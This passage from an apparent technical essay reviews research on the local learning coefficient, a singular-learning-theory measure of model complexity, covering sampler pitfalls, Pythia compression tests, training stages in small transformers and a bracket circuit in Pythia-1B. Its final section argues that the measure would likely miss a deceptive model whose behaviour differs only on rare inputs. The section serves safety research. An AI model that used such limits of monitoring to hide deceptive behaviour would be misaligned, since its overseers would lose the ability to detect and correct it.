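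The generalising formula is also slightly too high for this task because it doesn't account for an extra freedom in the weights. Every input contains exactly one first number and one second number, so adding a constant to all of a neuron's weights for the first number and subtracting it from all its weights for the second leaves the output unchanged. Correcting for this lowers the result by less than 1%.

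In the experiments, λ̂ for the trained networks rose linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts. But the parameter count, 3pK, also rises linearly with both, so the experiments can't distinguish the formula from a plain parameter count.

Cullen and colleagues didn't compare absolute values, because estimates for the same trained model varied by orders of magnitude when they changed only the sampler's settings. The estimates had a log-linear relationship to γ. They concluded that exact comparisons between theory and estimates are difficult, and that researchers must keep the settings fixed when comparing estimates with each other.

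With fixed settings, the λ̂ estimates from 100 training runs rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples climbed, although the researchers computed them from the training data alone. The sum of the Hessian's curvatures behaved similarly until the network had generalised, so λ̂ added little information during grokking itself. After that, the sum rose while λ̂ kept falling.

### Image classifiers

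For most networks, the only available test is whether λ̂ behaves as a measure of complexity should. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR10 images while varying the learning rate, batch size or momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum regularise training implicitly, steering it towards certain solutions without an explicit penalty. In each case, stronger regularisation went with lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. The training loss could not distinguish most of the runs because it had reached zero in them.

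The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that λ̂ detected degeneracy rather than curvature. The sampler took at most 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷. With CIFAR10's 50,000 training images and β = 1/log n, the short-run formula above implies that a quadratic direction with curvature 0.1 contributed about 0.12 instead of 0.5, and one with curvature 0.01 only about 0.014. If stronger regularisation also led to solutions with lower curvature, λ̂ would have fallen even without a change in degeneracy.

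### Compression and the Pythia models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* offers a theorem and a more demanding test. The theorem addresses the problem that Hoogland and van Wingerden had called open, how to extend minimum description length to singular models. Imagine a sender who first transmits a model and then transmits the data, encoded with that model's help. The proof constructs a code in which the message is longer than the best possible encoding of the data by

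λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a bounded amount. The code gives short names to models that fill a large share of parameter space, and it describes each model only to a precision of about 1/n, since n data points can't justify more. For n = 10,000 and m = 1, the leading term is about 660 bits when λ = 50 and about 6,600 bits when λ = 500.

The theorem assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the model matches their distribution exactly. The paper calls the first assumption a severe weakness when the data is language. The theorem also shows only that such a code exists, not that any practical compression method comes close to it.

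A less formal argument connects λ to quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of levels. The rounding is harmless if all the settings that round to the same values have low loss. Comparing volumes then suggests that each weight needs about

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

bits, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the tolerated increase in loss. This is only a rough guide, because a region can have a small volume and still stick out of the low-loss area.

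The researchers tested the idea on Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. For each snapshot of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they found the smallest number of levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Snapshots with higher λ̂ needed more levels, and straight lines fitted the relationship with R² = 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

That figure is based on selected snapshots. The study used those from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and dropped later ones because training appeared to have become unstable. It also left out step 90,000 for the 14-million and 70-million-parameter models, where the quantisation method failed. The fits omit further points, which appear as transparent in the plots but aren't listed by step in the paper.

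It is also unclear whether the lines confirm the theory. The theory predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, rises linearly with λ. The paper's introduction describes a linear relationship between λ and the number of bits, but its results and captions describe one between λ and the number of levels. These are different predictions, though both relationships can look linear over a narrow range.

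The absolute numbers don't match. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which the paper lists as a problem. If λ = 500 and d = 6.9 billion, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, whereas rounding each weight to one of two levels takes one bit. The sampler's settings may explain part of the gap. The researchers used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 because sampling was unstable at the theoretically justified temperature. With those values, even a quadratic direction with a curvature of 10 contributes only half of what it should.

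Training time could also explain the close fit. In most of the models, λ̂ and the required number of levels both rose during training, so they would be correlated even if they were otherwise unrelated. The paper reports that plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. The other compression tests gave less clear results. When the weight matrices were factorised, the largest model's curve flattened late in training, and when attention heads were removed, the results were too irregular to compare with λ̂. The study supports λ̂ as a rough indicator of how compressible a snapshot is, but it is weak evidence that the estimates are close to the true λ.

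### Measuring the volume directly

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume itself instead of its exponent. They start at the trained network and move away in random directions until its behaviour has changed by a chosen amount. They use these distances to calculate the share of parameter space that the surrounding region fills, weighted by the distribution used to initialise the network.

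The simple version is correct on average, but a typical estimate is millions of orders of magnitude too small, because a few very long directions account for almost all of the volume and random sampling nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often and correct for the uneven sampling. Their estimates still tend to be too low but are very unlikely to be much too high, so when two versions disagree, the larger estimate is probably better.

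Scherlis and Belrose's "Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random" estimates that, for a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost identically is 1 in 10^360,000,000. This is nearly 40 bits per parameter, more than the 16 or 32 bits normally used to store one, so the figure can't be the length of the network's shortest description. It may still be useful for comparing networks. In the paper's experiments, networks that had overfitted their training data occupied smaller regions of parameter space than networks that generalised well.

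This method has some advantages over λ̂. It measures volume at a tolerance the researcher chooses, so it doesn't depend on a limit that real networks may never reach. It needs few samples, and it works away from a minimum because it can compare the perturbed network's outputs with the original network's instead of using the loss. But it only counts parameter settings that can be reached in a straight line from the original network without exceeding the tolerance. It also lacks λ's invariance, since a volume changes with the units of the parameters.

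### Which comparisons are safe

The safest use of λ̂ is to compare snapshots of one model from a single training run, using the same data, n, β, γ, step size and number of steps. Comparing separately trained copies of the same architecture is also reasonable, as in the ResNet18 experiments. In both cases, a change in the scale of the weights or in the curvature can still look like a change in degeneracy, so it helps to repeat the measurement with several values of γ and check whether the models stay in the same order.

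Comparing models of different sizes is much riskier because the sampler usually needs different settings for each. In the Pythia study, the step size fell from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, and the sampler ran for half as many steps on the larger models. A difference in λ̂ between two of these models could come entirely from the sampler settings.

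## What the coefficient shows while models train

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a network during training. Researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, throughout a training run and estimate λ̂ at each one. They then look for plateaus, rises and falls in λ̂ and check whether the network's behaviour or internal workings changed at the same points.

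Hoogland and van Wingerden expected this to reveal "hidden" transitions in large models. The loss is an average over thousands of small subtasks, so a new mechanism that serves only one of them may hardly change it. In the comments, a reader suggested testing the idea on induction heads. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention heads to carry information from one position in a text to another. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word fragment and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. Once a text has mentioned "Dursley", for example, the model can complete the name from its first letter.

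Induction heads form even in small models that take little compute to train, so researchers can repeat the test many times. More broadly, the reader hoped that λ̂ would reveal new capabilities that no existing benchmark covers. Hoogland and van Wingerden replied that they hoped so too and were already working on induction heads.

### Two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two models. One, with about 3 million parameters, learned to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in ordinary text. The other, with about 50,000, learned to do linear regression from examples. Each sequence contained pairs of x and y that followed a linear rule plus noise, and the model had to predict y for a new x. The rule changed with every sequence, so the model couldn't memorise it.

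The researchers smoothed the λ̂ curve and put a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. They then looked for changes in each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
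| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Some heads start attending to the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
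| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Continues to get worse on them |
| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change |

The induction mechanism therefore forms in two stages. The heads that attend to the previous token form first, followed by the induction heads that depend on them. Hoogland and van Wingerden reported this to the reader who had suggested the test, and described the first stage as a transition in which the loss changes only slightly while complexity falls.

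That description overstates the case. In the third language stage the loss fell by 0.18 in 2,000 steps, about twice as fast per step as in the fourth, and the fall in λ̂ was only about 3% of the preceding rise. The fall in λ̂ is still unlikely to be noise, because the first four stages appeared in all five runs that the researchers started from different random settings.

The regression model is a much better example. In its third and fourth stages, the loss fell by only 0.12 over 280,000 steps, while λ̂ fell by about a third of its earlier rise. During this time the model kept improving on typical inputs but became less accurate on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the signals passing through, went to zero, so the model's output came to depend on only a few dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this made many other parameters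 irrelevant, which would explain part of the fall in λ̂.

This result comes close to what Hoogland and van Wingerden wanted for AI safety, because the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs changed while the ordinary test loss barely moved. But λ̂ fell as the model became more fragile, so a lower value is not necessarily a good sign. λ̂ also didn't show which inputs were affected, which the researchers found out by testing large inputs directly.

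One of the paper's authors had predicted in mid-2023 that such stages should exist, because a fall in λ at constant loss lowers the free energy. The prediction didn't specify when one would occur or what it would involve. Hoogland and colleagues say that a full theoretical account is still missing, and deep linear networks don't provide one because their λ only rises.

The researchers call their evidence "suggestive", partly because they didn't show that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure. The stage boundaries also depend on how much they smoothed the curve, how often they saved checkpoints and how close to zero the slope had to be. But a separate method supports the existence of stages. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* describes how they tracked the models' outputs during training, reduced them to a few dimensions and found distinct stages in the resulting path.

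The approach came from a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues on a toy model of superposition, in which a small network has to represent more features than it has dimensions. The network switched abruptly between ways of encoding the features, and λ̂ changed suddenly at the same time. Researchers could work out the toy model's possible encodings in advance, but in a language model they have to discover what changed.

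### Single heads and chosen data

A single λ̂ for a whole network can't show which part of it changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated λ̂ for one attention head at a time by letting the sampler vary only that head's weights. They could also measure the loss on a more specific dataset, such as computer code, instead of the training data.

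They used the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' λ̂ curves started out similar and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the heads' functions, which the algorithm had no information about. In the second layer, heads with low λ̂ followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, while heads with high λ̂ had memorised many common token sequences. This fits the intuition that a long list is more complex than a short rule. It is the kind of evidence from real networks needed to answer Skalse's objection, though it doesn't settle it.

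The two induction heads ended training with almost identical values of λ̂. When λ̂ was measured on code, however, one head had a much higher value, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues tested this by disabling each head in turn and finding the tokens where the predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters, which supported the hypothesis.

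The refined coefficient also helps explain the third language stage. Wang and colleagues made new estimates on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple sequences. These estimates were similar to those on ordinary text early in training, but fell relative to them from about the third stage. The researchers interpret this as the heads losing some of their information about simple sequences, which frees capacity for other tasks. Some of the heads with the largest declines later became previous-token or induction heads. Others still seemed to work on token sequences, which led the researchers to a previously unknown circuit that uses heads in both layers to predict longer sequences.

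These estimates need more caution than λ̂ for a whole model. The definition of the refined coefficient assumes that the head's weights are at a local minimum of the loss on the chosen data. A model trained on a mixture of text need not be at a minimum for code alone. Wang and colleagues say they have reason to think the ordering of the heads is correct, but they don't claim that the values are accurate.

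Researchers at Timaeus have since taken this further with susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to small changes in the data. A susceptibility is calculated for each combination of component and data, so together they give much more detail than a single value of λ̂.

### A bracket circuit in a billion-parameter model

Researchers had applied λ̂ and susceptibilities to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' outputs. But nobody had independently identified a mechanism in any of these models, so there was nothing to check the measurements against. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, supplied such a mechanism for Pythia-1B.

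The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". Pythia-1B's top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the positions where the string had a closing bracket. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal. When its predictions were limited to the four types of closing bracket, it was correct 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues first looked for the circuit without using any geometry. Pythia-1B has 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the blocks that process each position separately. They disabled components and traced the effects, which identified 26 that perform the task in five stages, from recognising each bracket to choosing the answer. To check this, they removed the part of the components' output that encodes which brackets are still open. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random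 parts of the same size left it between 58% and 63%.

They then measured the geometry around each component at all 154 public checkpoints. Their loss was the difference between the altered model's predictions and the checkpoint's own. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, which avoids a problem that affects most estimates during training. They kept only parameter changes that barely affected the predictions.

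Within that region, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. For the smaller changes, the curvature predicted the average increase in loss to within 0.04%. Higher-order terms made up only about 0.03% of a typical estimate at low sampling temperatures, where they might have mattered more. Curvature therefore determined λ̂ almost entirely, through the formula ½ × τa/(τa + γ) given earlier.

In that formula, λ̂ is proportional to the sum of all the curvatures at high temperatures (small τ). At low temperatures, it approximately counts the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold, which is closer to the theoretical λ. The curvatures in Pythia-1B have no gap between large and small values, so the count never settled. Multiplying τ by 100 at the low-temperature end raised the count roughly sixteenfold. This is expected under Vaintrob's thermodynamic reading, in which the measured complexity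 depends on the resolution.

Ji and colleagues measured a component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and recording how much the predictions changed. They then asked whether geometry and causal effect changed together during training, after adjusting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

| Geometric measure | Correlation with changes in the component's own causal effect | For the 26 circuit components | Correlation with the model-wide trend |
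|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of curvatures | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Low-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The values are median rank correlations for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. The model-wide trend is the median causal effect of all the components.

The sum of curvatures tracks the model-wide trend almost as well as it tracks the importance of individual components, so it shows that components in general are becoming more important but gives little indication of which ones. The low-temperature count is more specific to each component, but it almost fails for the circuit, where it would be most useful. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit's components became more influential by acting more strongly along directions that already mattered. The count doesn't capture this because it includes each direction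 only once, however steep it becomes.

The best measure was how sensitive the predictions are to slightly scaling a component's output up or down. This sensitivity is also a curvature, but in one direction instead of millions. Its success is unsurprising because setting the output to zero is a larger change of the same kind. Once the researchers took this sensitivity into account, the sum of curvatures had almost no remaining association with causal effect.

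At the final checkpoint, λ̂ ranked the components in roughly the same order as their causal effects, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, though that test covered only 177 positions. Changing the units of the parameters and the size of the perturbations raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. How well λ̂ matches causal effects therefore depends heavily on choices unrelated to what the components do.

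### What this means for the post's case against curvature

Hoogland and van Wingerden were right that simple summaries of curvature can miss what λ̂ detects. In the regression transformer, the sum of the curvatures and the largest curvature revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 120,000, the curvature rose while λ̂ continued to fall.

But the post's toy examples suggested a stronger claim, that the higher-order shape of the loss matters because the Hessian doesn't capture it. The loss in those examples has only higher-order terms. In Pythia-1B, such terms hardly mattered as long as the predictions stayed intact. λ̂ and the sum of curvatures disagreed in the regression transformer, but this doesn't contradict the Pythia-1B result, because λ̂ can differ from that sum and still depend only on curvature. For example, one direction with curvature 1,000 gives the same sum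 as a thousand directions with curvature 1, but the number of curved directions is very different.

The bracket study covers one model and one artificial task, and measures each component separately, so it can't rule out that higher-order terms matter for whole networks or other kinds of data. But given its results, anyone who claims that λ̂ has detected something beyond curvature should calculate the curvature part of the estimate and subtract it.

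Ji and colleagues also tested ordinary SGLD with the standard software's settings. It moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size, and no run stayed in the region where predictions were preserved. The estimates were negative in at least 21 of 24 cases because the sampler had started to train the model on the bracket data. The small dataset of 128 strings probably made this worse, and sampling on a model's original training data may cause less drift. When the weights were pulled back hard enough to prevent the drift, the loss no longer affected where the sampler went.

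In a separate set of runs with a much weaker pull, the whole model's average loss rose from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 expected from random guessing. The estimates for individual components from these runs still rose as the model developed an internal representation of how far back the last unmatched bracket was, which none of the careful local measurements did. SGLD estimates can therefore contain useful information about development even when the sampling has moved outside the neighbourhood that λ describes. But the association almost vanished for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so the estimates couldn't be used to tell when the representation formed.

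### Could λ̂ warn of a dangerous change?

None of these studies predicted a particular transition before it happened. The method for finding stages makes prediction difficult, because researchers can recognise a plateau only after seeing what λ̂ does next. The researchers also knew what to look for, since others had described induction heads in 2022 and tests for them already existed. When λ̂ changes in a new model, someone still has to work out what the change means, and it may mean nothing important. For each small transformer, the researchers found no significant change in the final stage.

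λ̂ could still be useful as an alarm that tells researchers which checkpoints to examine. It requires no prior theory of what a model is learning, unlike measures designed for a specific mechanism. The cost is a concern: the estimates for the 3-million-parameter language model took about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor, though later runs with fewer samples were much cheaper. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the ability to learn from examples in the input, to produce separate plateaus.

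That is a serious limitation for detecting deception, because a deceptive model might behave differently only in rare situations. Suppose a behaviour matters on 1 in 10,000 inputs, and a direction in parameter space has curvature 10 on those inputs and none on the rest. Its average curvature is 0.001. This direction would add 0.5 to the true λ, but only about 0.0001 to λ̂ with the settings for the small language model, where nβ was about 22 and γ was 100. Even a thousand such directions would add only about 0.1 to λ̂, far less than the smallest change in the table of stages.

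Estimating λ̂ on the rare inputs alone would reveal the behaviour, but researchers would first have to know which inputs those are, and then they could run the model on them and see what it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises a similar doubt about the whole field, saying it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.
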